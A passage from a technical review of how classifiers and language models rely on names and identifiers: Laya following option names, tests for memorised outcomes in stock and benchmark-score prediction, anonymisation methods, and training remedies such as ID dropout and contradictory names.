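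The effect was smaller in the released version, where blocking the same connections lowered name-following from 54.1% to 28.1%. Blocking them in all 28 layers lowered it to 10.9%, so the released version also uses names in other layers.

In an experiment relevant to the dispute about the decision head, the researchers copied parts of another version of Laya into the ordinary fine-tuned version. They had fine-tuned this other version on questions with reassigned names, and it rarely followed names. On two of the four sets of questions, copying only the decision head left name-following at 75.0%, while copying the whole model lowered it to 14.4%. The preference for names therefore seems to lie in the main network and not in the head.

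The study also tested whether an auditor could have used attention weights, which show how much each token takes in from the others, to find the parts of the model that rely on names. Across groups of four layers, the average weight on the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking the connection, but this figure is rough because it comes from only 13 overlapping groups. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's weight on names and the effect of switching it off was 0.01. The head with the most weight on names, 74.8%, was not among the 20 with the largest effect, and the head with the second-largest effect put almost no weight on names. A head can matter by passing on information that another head has collected, which its own attention weights don't show.

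No single head was responsible, so removing one would not stop the model from following names. Switching off the ten most influential heads lowered name-following only from 75.0% to 66.9% on the two sets of questions that the researchers had not used to choose those heads.

Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down 12 predictions, and 9 failed. For example, they expected the network to read names in its first third. These failures are a good reason to trust interventions more than intuitions about where a network does something, and not to assume that layers 14 to 17 matter in other models. The study covers only one architecture. A language model wrote all the questions, which come from only four sets of options, and the inputs are short, averaging about 100 tokens. The network might use different connections for longer texts with detailed definitions.

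### When letters help and when they hurt

Letters worked better than meaningful names on PolicyBench, but they lowered Laya's accuracy by 5 points on the film reviews and sentence pairs. Sun and Xu found a much larger loss on 683 questions with 3 to 16 options. Replacing the names with letters lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8% and changed 52.4% of the answers. Moving each name to a neighbouring definition lowered it further, to 15.5%.

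One reason for the difference is that names are more informative in some tasks than in others. PolicyBench puts the whole rule in the definitions, so the names can only distract. In ordinary classification, a name like "refund" is good evidence about which option is right, and replacing it with a letter removes that evidence.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss in Sun and Xu's test depended heavily on the number of options. Letters lowered accuracy only from 49.5% to 48.5% on questions with four options, but from 64.6% to 14.1% on questions with 16. The right option came first in 14.1% of the 16-option questions, so Laya may have chosen the first option almost every time.

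A likely cause is that Laya cut the definitions short. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, explain that Laya by default allows 192 tokens for the question and all its options together. If the options don't fit, it shortens them to an equal length, which for 16 options is:

(192 − 16) / 16 = 11 tokens each

The name comes first, so a meaningful name is kept while most of a long definition is lost. If the name is a letter, the model may have almost nothing left to tell the options apart.

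In their own test with 24 options and long definitions, accuracy was 4% to 5%, about what guessing would give. Raising the limit to 768 tokens brought a fine-tuned version of Laya to 38%. When the definitions were short enough to fit within the original limit, raising it changed none of 468 answers. Nobody has tested whether the limit affects results on Sun and Xu's questions, but such an effect would be consistent with the collapse at 16 options. It would also be consistent with the attention study, where letters lowered the released version's accuracy only from 69.9% to 68.1% on questions with short definitions and up to 12 options.

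Before using letters, a caller should check that the definitions are complete enough to decide the question and that the model receives them in full. Sun and Xu recommend neutral names as a remedy, but their results with many options show that this works only when both conditions hold.

### The two-call test

Azizi and colleagues reduce these experiments to a test that needs only two requests per case. It requires no correct answers and no access to the model's weights, so it also works on a commercial service. An auditor can run it as follows:

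1. Choose a question whose definitions are sufficient to answer it without the names, and check that the model receives them in full.
2. Send a case with the usual names and record the probability of each option.
3. Send the same case again with neutral names. Keep the text, the question, the definitions and their order exactly the same.
4. Match the options by definition and compare the probabilities.
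5. Repeat this for a few hundred cases and count how often the chosen definition changes.

If the service can answer identical requests differently, the auditor should also send the first request twice and use the difference between the two answers as a baseline. For Jev, the two answers differed in at most 1.3% of decisions.

If the probabilities are always identical under both sets of names, as they were for VON, the names almost certainly have no influence. The definitions then have to be good enough on their own, since VON did no better than guessing without them. If only the chosen options are identical, the evidence is weaker, because a model that can't do the task may give the same answer to every case either way. A few cases with known answers are enough to rule this out.

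If the probabilities differ, the names affect the decision, but the auditor needs labelled cases to tell whether they make it better or worse. To find out whether the model follows a name even when the definition contradicts it, the auditor also has to swap the usual names and compare the flip rate with the rate for a neutral pair.

A confidence threshold cannot replace the second request. With the usual names on the reviews and sentence pairs, laya-typed-decisions was generally more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones (AUC 0.81 for separating the two by confidence). When names contradicted definitions, it was generally more confident in its wrong answers (AUC 0.24), so a program that accepted only confident answers would have kept many of the wrong ones.

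The test can also flag individual decisions when a caller has to keep meaningful names. On PolicyBench, laya-typed-decisions gave different answers with the usual names than with letters on 19.0% of the tickets, and about 90% of its answers to those tickets with the usual names were wrong. On the remaining tickets it was right 89.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% overall.

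## Testing language models that already know the names

Option names such as "escalate" and "hold" are ordinary words, but a company or an AI model may be the subject of thousands of pages in a language model's pretraining data. Even if an auditor keeps every record of Apple out of the training set, the language model will still have learned what Apple is from pretraining, and perhaps how its shares moved in the month in question.

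A held-out entity is therefore new only to the part of the predictor that the auditor trained. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model to predict share prices from news and tests it on 100 held-out companies. The model might do well because it has learned to interpret news or because it has memorized how those shares moved, and the test results don't show which.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested what language models remember about economic indicators, headlines, share returns and companies' conference calls. The models could recall exact values of important indicators from before their training cutoff, the date their training data ends. The researchers argue that nobody can measure forecasting skill in that period, because any forecast could come from skill or memory. Telling the models to respect historical boundaries did not prevent the recall.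 A model that fails to state a figure on request may still have memorised it, so such tests give only a lower bound on memorisation.

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were about as good as existing benchmarks when prompts simulated a past date, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate.

### Three tests and their confounds

An auditor can test for recall by giving the model only the name, replacing the name with a pseudonym, or using cases from after the training cutoff, but each test has a confound.

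| Test | Result expected from recall | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | The model still predicts well | The name reveals a size, version or industry |
| Pseudonym | The model predicts worse | The task needs the name, or the edit damaged the text |
| After the cutoff | The model predicts worse | The newer cases are harder |

Each test can also miss recall. A model may recall an outcome only when given other details from the text, so it does badly with the name alone. It may identify the entity behind a pseudonym. It may also apply what it learned about an older, related entity to a new one, such as version 5 of a model whose version 4 was famous.

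For the cutoff test, the auditor has to decide what must be new. Apple is much older than any language model, but its share price next month is not in any training data. With AI benchmark scores, the system, the benchmark or only the score may be new. If only the score is new, the training data may still contain a lot about the system and the benchmark.

Each test needs a control for its confounds. For the name-only test, the auditor can compare the language model with a simple predictor that uses features of the name but was not trained on text about the entity. For the cutoff test, the same simple predictor shows whether newer cases are harder to predict in general. For the pseudonym test, the auditor can make the same replacement in cases from after the cutoff, where the model has no outcome to recall.

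### What Claude knows about AI systems

Shan and colleagues ran the name-only test on AI systems. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly ranked 81.7% of pairs of systems by accuracy when given only their names and five sample questions from the benchmark. It ranked 82.0% correctly when the description also gave each system's provider, release date, reasoning effort and the software that runs it. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 1.1 points, so the extra facts did not measurably improve its rankings.

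Claude's typical error in estimating a system's accuracy rose from 14.1 to 21.1 percentage points across 71 cases when the system's name, provider and release date were hidden. Always guessing 50% gives an error of 21.7 points.

The control, a regression on names, developers and release dates, got 74.4% of the pairs right. These features are therefore enough to reproduce about three quarters of Claude's advantage over guessing.

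Shan and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between systems on a benchmark Claude could estimate in advance. They call this the share known in advance:

share known = 1 − variance of the errors / (reliability × variance of the true accuracies)

Suppose four systems have true accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and Claude estimates 50%, 65%, 65% and 80%. The errors are 10, 15, 5 and 10 points, with an average of 10 points and a variance of 12.5. The true accuracies have a variance of 125. If the true accuracies were perfectly reliable, the share of variance explained would be 1 − 12.5/125 = 90%.

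Claude's estimates were all too high in this example, but this doesn't lower the share, because the formula removes the average error. The share measures whether the estimates have the right order and spacing. Because a benchmark has a limited number of questions, some systems look better or worse by luck. The reliability corrects for this and is calculated by comparing the systems' accuracies on two halves of the questions. With a reliability of 0.8, only 100 of the 125 would be real differences, and the share would be 87.5%. Luck also affects the errors, and the formula doesn't correct for that, so the share is, if anything, slightly too low.

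On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, the share was 50% to 89%. All the benchmarks and systems predated Claude's training cutoff of June 2026. A predictor tested on such systems could therefore look good without learning anything from its other inputs. But the share does not show how Claude knew. Someone who had never seen a score but knew that newer and larger models usually do better would also get a share above zero. Computing the same share for the regression would show how much of it requires no memory of particular systems.

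### Systems and benchmarks from after the cutoff

Older models' recall seems to drop sharply for systems released after their training cutoff. GPT-4.1, which has a cutoff of June 2024, was compared with a rule that ranks newer systems higher. When each benchmark counts equally, GPT-4.1's accuracy at ordering pairs was 21 points above the rule's for systems released before the cutoff and 4 points below it for later ones. When each pair counts equally, its advantage falls from 14 points for the earlier systems to 3 for the later ones.

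For Claude Opus 5.5, Shan and colleagues used a public table of scores from the research organisation Epoch AI, which includes 44 systems released after Claude's cutoff. On these newer systems, Claude's advantage over release dates fell from 16 points to 8. The regression's performance fell by about as much, although it had no published text to recall. The newer systems were therefore harder to order from their names, developers and dates, so lost recall need not explain all of Claude's drop. Lost recall could still explain some of the drop, because Claude and the regression might have lost accuracy for different reasons. For example, a new naming scheme might reduce the regression's accuracy more than Claude's.

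On the newer systems, Claude was only 3 points better than the regression, and the 90% interval reaches zero. Its remaining advantage over release dates came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against those of other developers. Within either group, it did no better than release dates. Claude appears to have used the developers' reputations, a proxy that will work only while those reputations hold. The newer systems were still predictable from their published scores on other benchmarks, which ordered 83% of the pairs correctly.

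Eight benchmarks in the table were themselves newer than the cutoff. On these, Claude's estimates explained 49% of the variance between systems, while release dates explained 35%. But Claude ordered only 2 percentage points more of the pairs correctly than release dates did (interval −1 to 6). In all tests on Epoch's table, the prompt named the benchmark and contained no sample questions, so the results are not directly comparable with the 81.7%.

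### A shortcut or a useful prior?

An identifier shortcut fails when the name is new or reassigned, and Claude's estimates are much weaker for new systems. Whether this is a fault depends on what the predictor is for. Shan and colleagues built theirs for a contest in which a predictor sees up to 31 of a system's graded answers and must forecast the rest. Before any answers arrive, the name is almost the only useful information. They therefore started from Claude's estimate and let it count as four answers:

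prediction = (correct answers + 4 × adjusted estimate) / (answers seen + 4)

The adjustment moves Claude's estimate a quarter of the way towards 50%, so an estimate of 90% based on the system's name becomes a starting prediction of 80%. The system's own results can quickly outweigh this starting prediction. If it gets only 3 of its first 12 answers right, the prediction falls to (3 + 3.2) / 16 = 39%.

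In trial runs on hidden benchmarks, this starting guess lowered the average squared error before the first answer from 0.250 to 0.199 and helped in 33 of 39 cases. In simulations, it hardly mattered after about seven answers. It also made no measurable difference overall on eight benchmarks the researchers had not used in development, so known names do not guarantee a benefit.

Claude's estimate is legitimate as a starting guess about a well-known system. It would be a shortcut if a developer presented the 82.0% as evidence that Claude can predict a system's performance from a description. The same estimate would also mislead someone forecasting how the first system from an unknown laboratory will perform.

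*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) tries to separate a model's recall of particular price movements from its general opinion of a company in stock prediction. It reports strong recall for well-known shares such as Apple and Nvidia but nearly random predictions for obscure companies. The method involves asking the model whether a share went up or down after various dates. Confidence that varies a lot between dates suggests that the model has memorized particular price movements. The method treats steady confidence as a general opinion about the company and leaves it in place. But a stable opinion can also come from hindsight. A model trained on text about Nvidia's rise may be optimistic about Nvidia at every date, including dates when few investors were.

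### Score predictors with hidden names

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, ran the pseudonym test on AI benchmark scores. They collected public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them and asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores. For each hidden score, the prompt gave the results of the five models whose other scores were most similar to the target model's. One version of the prompt used the real names of models and benchmarks, and the other used pseudonyms.

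| Predictor | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with real names | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 with anonymised names | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | 4.63 |

BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's statistical method, uses only the table of scores. GPT-5.5 did about as well as BenchPress when the model and benchmark names were hidden, and seeing the real names lowered GPT-5.5's error by about a quarter. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute this improvement to the models' reputations, the meaning of the benchmarks' names and possibly memorised leaderboards.

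The experiment can't separate these causes, because it hid both kinds of name at once and all the scores were public. Knowing that a benchmark consists of hard mathematics problems is a legitimate advantage, but remembering the missing score is not. Hiding only the models' names, then only the benchmarks' names, would narrow down the source of the advantage. Repeating the test on scores published after the cutoff would rule out memorisation.

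Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, hid only the name of the benchmark. They asked GPT-5 to predict the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from descriptions of the task and test conditions, with dataset names and results removed. In a check of 60 descriptions, they found one that was incompletely anonymised and none that revealed the score.

GPT-5's average error was 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 points for results from 2025, after its cutoff. Always predicting the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. This is good evidence that GPT-5 did not depend on remembering the results, but many of the 2025 papers used older datasets that it might have read about. The 549 results from 2025 on datasets introduced in the same paper are a better test. The error on these was 15.1 points, compared with 14.7 on the older datasets.

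Park and colleagues also predicted 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. The error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for always predicting the average score. In another experiment, they changed only the number of answer options in 50 descriptions, from 2 up to 20. GPT-5 predicted lower scores when there were more options in every case, so it was using the descriptions. It is unknown whether the real scores would have fallen by the same amount.

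These results are compatible with those of Shan and colleagues. Park and colleagues asked how hard a task is for two famous models, while Shan and colleagues asked which of many systems is better. GPT-5 could judge the difficulty of a new task from its description, but the system descriptions given to Claude added little to what the names already suggested.

A model's name matters less when the predictor can examine the model's answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself, had answered multiple-choice questions correctly. The predictor received each question, the chosen letter and the answering model's name. When they retrained it without the name, its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, and its AUC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Qwen3-8B can often answer the question itself, so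 it can recognise a wrong letter whichever model chose it.

The researchers used only the letter because a model's writing style could have revealed its identity. When given the full answers, the predictor was right on 80.0% of those from Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training records. A predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record was right on 78.7%, so the first predictor's accuracy did not depend on having seen that record.

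### Company names in stock prediction

Knowing a name can also make predictions worse. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price. They simulated buying shares after good news and shorting them after bad news, holding each position for about a day.

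They distinguish two effects of the name. *Look-ahead* occurs when the model has learned from its training data what happened right after the headline. *Distraction* occurs when general information it has learned about the company interferes with its reading of the headline. For example, the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neutral. A model trained on reports of the poor earnings may label it bad news, while a model that has learned only that Google did well in 2019 may label it good news.

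To remove both effects, they replaced each company's name with "Blahblahblah". The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The web headlines cover companies of all sizes, while the Thomson Reuters headlines cover only large ones.

| Headlines | Period | Real names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Before the cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Thomson Reuters | Before the cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 |
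| Web | After the cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters | After the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Before the cutoff, the real names lowered the return by 5.9 points in one collection and 3.1 in the other. Glasserman and Lin reason as follows:

effect of the names = look-ahead + distraction

Look-ahead can only raise returns, so if the sum is −5.9, distraction must have lowered them by at least 5.9 points. The sum is only the net effect, so look-ahead could have added nothing, or it could have added 10 points while distraction reduced returns by 15.9. The evidence is also clearer for Thomson Reuters (p = 0.017) than for the web headlines (p = 0.066), and neither difference after the cutoff is significant at the 5% level.

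One example shows how hindsight might cause distraction. GPT-3.5 called it good news that Facebook did not plan to extend European privacy law globally, but called the same news bad when "Blahblahblah" replaced the company's name. Facebook's shares fell by 0.6% in the next trading period, then rose by over 25% during the rest of the quarter. Given the real name, the model may have drawn on the later rise, which did not help predict the initial fall.

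### When the model sees through the disguise

A headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple without naming it, so Glasserman and Lin also looked up each company's main products in a Google database and replaced those. But one of their examples replaces "Microsoft" and "Xbox" and leaves in "Halo Infinite", a game many readers would connect with Microsoft. If GPT-3.5 identified some of the disguised companies, their comparison measured only part of the effect of the model's prior knowledge about them.

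Longer texts contain many more clues. In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) tested whether calls in which managers discuss their company's results with analysts could help predict which companies would later have to correct their published accounts. They masked the names of companies and people, then compared 109 calls that came before such a correction with 218 similar calls from other companies.

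A language model with 27 billion parameters named the exact stock ticker for 66% of the masked transcripts. None of these tickers appeared in the input, so the model had not copied them. It recognised 71% of the companies without a correction but only 57% of those with one, so whether it recognised a company was a clue to whether that company had a correction.

In the name-only test, the model received just the company's name and the date of the call. Its AUC was 0.651, compared with 0.665 when it received the masked transcript. The model came out in 2026, after all the corrections, so its training data may have included them.

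Two predictors can have similar scores and still use different information, so similar scores don't show that the transcript added almost nothing. When Efe and colleagues added the transcript score to a combination of the name-only score and public facts about the companies, the AUC rose by 0.060. The interval runs from −0.01 to 0.13, so the transcript may have helped noticeably or not at all.

Better disguises are possible, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Anonymization and Information Loss* by comparing two methods on similar calls. When standard software replaced names, dates and numbers with placeholders, GPT-4o-mini still identified 66.9% of the companies. In the other method, a language model masks the text and a separate one tries to identify the company and date. If it succeeds, the text is paraphrased and tested again, for up to three rounds. This reduced identification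 to 9.0%. A stronger model might recognise more, so an auditor should run the identification test with the model under audit.

Web search can also undo anonymisation. When Park and colleagues let GPT-5 search the web, about 70% of the papers behind their anonymised descriptions became identifiable, so they switched to a search tool that excluded those papers.

### What anonymising removes

Thorough anonymization can also remove facts that the task requires. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 11 benchmarks, using both the original questions and versions that replaced names and other identifying details with numbered placeholders. The table shows some of the scores.

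| Benchmark | Model | Original | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answering from supplied documents) | GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| MMLU-PRO (academic knowledge) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| MUSR (reasoning in several steps) | GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.78 |

In a question about the cause of a solar eclipse, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered locations. The correct answer then said that the Moon blocks one unnamed place from another, and the model chose a different option. In another question, placeholders replaced the euro's price in dollars on two days, so it was impossible to tell whether the euro had risen. Neither error is evidence that the model relied on a memorised answer.

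The number of names in a text did not predict how much anonymising it lowered scores. RGB and MUSR both have long texts with many names, but only RGB scores fell sharply. In a MUSR story, the model may only need to know which placeholder refers to which person, and numbered placeholders preserve that. When the researchers replaced every name with the same generic marker, GPT-4o mini's score on MUSR fell to 0.52. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

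On TruthfulQA, four of the five models improved. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names trigger false associations, which would be another case of distraction. However, for one medical question, the software had replaced three of the four answer options, and the model got full marks for option A although the reference answer was C. Errors like these could explain small differences between scores, but not the drop on RGB.

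The researchers also conclude that more capable models rely more on names, because Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average and Teuken-7B, the weakest model, lost only 2.3. This is weak support, since Teuken-7B started from a much lower average. Relative to their original averages, the two models lost about 10% and 8%.

Wu and colleagues give an example from finance of information lost through anonymisation. A struggling retailer that announces 10,000 layoffs may be close to bankruptcy, while a profitable technology company that announces the same number may be controlling its costs carefully. After anonymisation, both become a company that will lay off a number of employees. Their software hid numbers as well as names, and keeping either the numbers or the names restored more of the predictive power than keeping places did. An auditor who wants to test only the effect of names should therefore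 leave the numbers in, although exact figures also make a company easier to recognise.

To separate lost information from lost recall, Wu and colleagues compared texts from before and after the cutoff. Their reasoning amounts to this calculation:

effect of recall = advantage of the original text before the cutoff − its advantage after the cutoff

The model can't have memorized outcomes from after the cutoff, so any advantage of the original text in that period must come from information that the disguise removed. The subtraction is valid only if this information is equally useful in both periods.

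GPT-4o-mini scored each company's risk of a lower credit rating within a year, using either the original text or a version with placeholders. After the model's training cutoff, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade for the original text and 4.7 points for the version with placeholders. Before the cutoff, the figures were about 5.6 and 3.8 points. The original text's advantage was therefore 1.8 points before the cutoff and 1.4 after, a difference that is small next to the standard errors of about 1.5 points in how much each figure changed between the periods. Anonymising had removed useful information, and there was little sign of recall. An auditor with data only from before the cutoff might have attributed the whole 1.8-point advantage to the model's memory.

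### Tests that leave the text unchanged

Some researchers test for recall without anonymising the names. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks the model whether the outcome went up or down and uses the answer probabilities to estimate how likely the model is to recall it. The paper then tests whether the model's forecasts are more accurate where recall is more likely. This method needs no retraining, but famous companies' outcomes might be both easier to recall and easier to forecast for other reasons.

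*Fake Date Tests* (2026) changes only the date in the prompt. With economic data up to May 2021, every model predicted higher growth when given the real date than when given a fake one. The models' explanations almost never mentioned later events, so reading them would not have revealed recall of those events. A real date can also supply legitimate background, such as the state of the pandemic at the time, so recall may not explain the whole difference.

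A more direct test compares language models trained only on text from before a given date with versions also trained on later text. *DatedGPT* (2026) makes this comparison in simulated trading, where the later text raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another. The ChronoGPT family of models showed no such gain. Training a separate model for every date is expensive, and the results apply only to those models, not to a commercial model that an auditor wants to test.

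The auditor can also collect forecasts before the outcome exists. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this with US economic indicators, collecting each forecast before the official release so that the model can't have memorized the number. The model can still rely on what it learned in training about a famous company or AI developer, so even a live test has to include new or little-known entities if the predictor is meant to work for them.

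## Training predictors to rely less on names

If a predictor has to work for new entities and an audit shows that it relies on names, its developer needs to change it. The right change depends on what the predictor should keep.

| What the predictor should keep | Remedy | What it can use for a new entity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the entity | Delete the identifier | The content |
| The general properties that the name suggests | Replace the name with those properties | The content and the properties |
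| The name, for cases where it helps | Train on some records with missing or contradictory names | The content and any general information in the name |
| What the data show about each known entity | Shrink each entity's effect towards the average | The content and the average |

### Deleting the field

Deleting names is the simplest remedy, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on known entities. In the worked example on variance, it lowers the explained variance from 0.78 to 0.20 for known entities and leaves it at 0.20 for new ones. Deletion helps with new entities only if the predictor learned less from the content because names were available in training, or if it predicts poorly when given an unknown name.

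Removing the option names from Laya's input helped two of the three versions that Azizi and colleagues tested on PolicyBench, where only the definitions state the rule. On the film reviews and sentence pairs, where the names are informative, removing them lowered the scores of all three versions by about 4 percentage points.

Deleting identifiers also fails if a hidden one remains. ET-BERT's developers removed the IP addresses, but the model could still recognise a connection by its sequence numbers.

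### Replacing the name with what it stands for

If a name is useful because it reveals a general property, the developer can supply that property directly. Peng and colleagues found that BERT did as well at relation extraction with the types of the named things as with their names, and that the version with types got 95.7% of the same sentences right as the version with names. But types lose some information, such as whether two names could belong to the same person.

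A predictor could use an AI model's size and architecture family instead of its name. ModelLens, which recommends AI models for a dataset, computes part of its score from only these two properties, sorting models into 21 size bands and 348 families. The network can apply what it has learned about a size band and family to a new model, but a family with only one member still identifies that model, just as a name would. Developers should count how many entities share each combination of properties before relying on them in place of names.

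### Hiding the name at random

A developer who wants to keep the name can hide it in some of the training records, so that the predictor also has to learn from the other fields. In 2020, Peng and colleagues used this idea to prepare BERT for relation extraction. They took 867,278 Wikipedia sentences and looked up in the database Wikidata how the two things in each sentence are related. They trained BERT to produce similar representations for sentences with the same relation, such as one about Elon Musk founding SpaceX and one about Bill Gates founding Microsoft.

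During this training, they replaced each name with a blank 70% of the time. They kept the rest because a network trained without names cannot learn which types of thing names refer to. The table gives F1 scores on TACRED after further training on 1% or all of its training data. "Matching the blanks" is an earlier method that also hides 70% of the names but pairs only sentences about the same two things.

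| Training data | Preparation | Text and names | Text only | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0.211 | 0.167 | 0.220 |
| 1% | Matching the blanks | 0.304 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| 1% | Peng and colleagues' method | 0.485 | 0.393 | 0.350 |
| All | None | 0.683 | 0.570 | 0.466 |
| All | Matching the blanks | 0.691 | 0.581 | 0.433 |
| All | Peng and colleagues' method | 0.695 | 0.593 | 0.450 |

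The preparation helped a lot when there was little training data and only slightly when there was more. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from hiding names. Both methods hide the same share of names, so the difference in their results must have another cause, most likely the more varied sentence pairs. With 1% of the data, the preparation also made BERT better at using names alone. Peng and colleagues think the model had learned to infer types from names, which would be a legitimate use, but they did not swap names to measure reliance directly.

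ModelLens hides its learned ID vectors in a similar way, which Cai and colleagues call *ID dropout*. Each time the network trains on a record, there is a 10% chance that a shared "unknown" vector replaces the AI model's ID vector, and a separate 10% chance that a second unknown vector replaces the dataset's. The network learns both unknown vectors during training. A new model gets the unknown model vector, which the network has often received in training. The combination of a new model and a new dataset is less familiar, because both IDs are replaced in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the training examples.

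Cai and colleagues used a weighted version of Kendall's tau to measure how well the system ranks models. The score is 1 for the correct order and about 0 for a random one, and mistakes near the top count more. ZAP is an earlier neural network that also predicts from descriptions of models and datasets.

| Test | ModelLens | ZAP | Ranking by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing results on known datasets | 0.868 | 0.763 | −0.021 |
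| 609 new datasets | 0.745 | 0.253 | 0.059 |
| 375 new models | 0.402 | 0.307 | 0.055 |

ModelLens did much better on new datasets than on new models, probably in part because it can still use the IDs of known models when the dataset is new. A model that does well on most datasets will usually do well on another, so a predictor can rank models on a new dataset while relying heavily on their IDs. On a different set of new datasets, matrix factorisation, which identifies models and datasets only by their IDs, scored 0.726, compared with 0.817 for ModelLens.

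These results don't measure how much ID dropout contributed, because the published ablations remove training objectives and input features but not the dropout. For example, tau on new datasets fell from 0.745 to 0.632 without the objective that scores whole rankings, to 0.703 without the one that compares pairs, and to 0.728 without the one that predicts each score. ID dropout also leaves the model's name and description visible, and Cai and colleagues found that they contain overlapping information that identifies the model.

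In a harder test, Cai and colleagues removed all records of 13 language model families, including Llama and Qwen, from the training data and compared the resulting predictor with one trained on every family. NDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten recommendations, was 0.723 without the families and 0.761 with them. They see this small difference as evidence that the predictor does not depend on memorised family results.

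That conclusion seems too strong, because weighted tau fell from 0.157 to −0.075, which is no better than a random order. NDCG can be high even for a bad ranking, as when sorting the 375 new models by number of downloads gave an NDCG@10 of 0.858 and a tau of −0.296. Holding out the families lowered tau from 0.568 to 0.135 in rankings that included Llama models, and from 0.502 to 0.089 in rankings that included Qwen models. ID dropout does not cover the family field, so the network received an untrained family vector. Hiding the family at random as well might have made the drop in tau smaller.

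### Training on names that contradict the content

Hiding names during training teaches a predictor to work without them, but may not change how it uses names it can see. Khan and colleagues, who traced how Laya uses option names, tested a stronger remedy. They fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 artificial examples, then repeated the fine-tuning with 761 renamed copies added. In some copies, letters, numbers or random strings replaced the option names. In others, each name moved to the next option's definition, and the correct answer remained the option with the right definition.

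They also trained versions whose copies had only neutral names or only shifted names. The table shows how the four versions answered 951 test questions.

| Names in the added copies | Followed the name after a swap | Followed the definition after a swap | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies added | 58.8% | 33.1% | 86.4% |
| Neutral only | 51.6% | 41.0% | 85.7% |
| Shifted only | 6.8% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
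| Neutral and shifted | 10.9% | 82.0% | 87.5% |

Neutral names made little difference. The 51.6% name-following rate with neutral names could be due to chance, since the rate ranged from 47.8% to 58.8% when the researchers repeated the ordinary fine-tuning with other random seeds. Shifted names nearly eliminated the shortcut without reducing accuracy with the original names. The mixed version used shifting as one of four ways of renaming. If the researchers used all four equally often, about 190 contradictory examples were enough.

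A simple model with two options shows why contradictions work. Suppose an option scores 1 point if its definition fits (the definition weight) and 3 points if its name fits (the name weight). With the usual cross-entropy loss, each example pushes the weights by 1 minus the probability of the right answer, in the direction that makes the right answer more likely.

| Example | Points, right option | Points, wrong option | Probability of right answer | Push on definition weight | Push on name weight |
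|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 4 | 0 | 98% | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Neutral names | 1 | 0 | 73% | +0.27 | 0 |
| Shifted names | 1 | 3 | 12% | +0.88 | −0.88 |

Training with the original names barely changes the weights, which is another case of gradient starvation. Neutral names increase the definition weight but don't change the name weight. Only the shifted names reduce the name weight. Laya's training uses a different loss, so the sizes of these changes are only illustrative.

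In this simple model, enough neutral examples would eventually raise the definition weight above the name weight. A real network can instead fit those examples by learning to use the definition when the name is a letter and the name when it is a word. This rule gives the right answer for every original and neutral example, so training would not correct it. Neutral names probably helped so little because the rule fails on every shifted example.

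The training shifted names in the same way as the test, so the model might have learned to handle only that shift. Khan and colleagues therefore also rearranged the names at random, excluding simple shifts, on questions with at least five options. The mixed version followed the name in 2.6% of cases, compared with 67.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The improvement carried over only partly to new sets of options. The researchers trained another pair of models without the questions about hardware failures and customer sentiment. Name-following fell from 68.2% to 27.3% on those questions, compared with a fall from 53.7% to 9.2% on the kinds of questions that were in the training data. A developer who wants the fix to work for any caller's options should therefore use many different sets of options in training.

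The retrained network still uses the names. When the researchers blocked the connections from each option's marker to its definition in layers 14 to 17, name-following in the mixed version rose from 11.2% to 55.9% on a sample of 320 questions. The training apparently strengthened the influence of the definitions but did not remove that of the names.

When a caller supplied no definitions, the mixed version was still right 83.0% of the time, compared with 83.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Blocking the connections to the names in layers 14 to 17 of the ordinary version, without retraining it, lowered name-following to 14.5% but also lowered accuracy without definitions to 61.5%.

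### When the developer cannot retrain the model

People who use another company's model usually can't retrain it. Azizi and colleagues tested several remedies that change only the request or how a program uses the answer. The table gives the accuracy of laya-typed-decisions on PolicyBench.

| Remedy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
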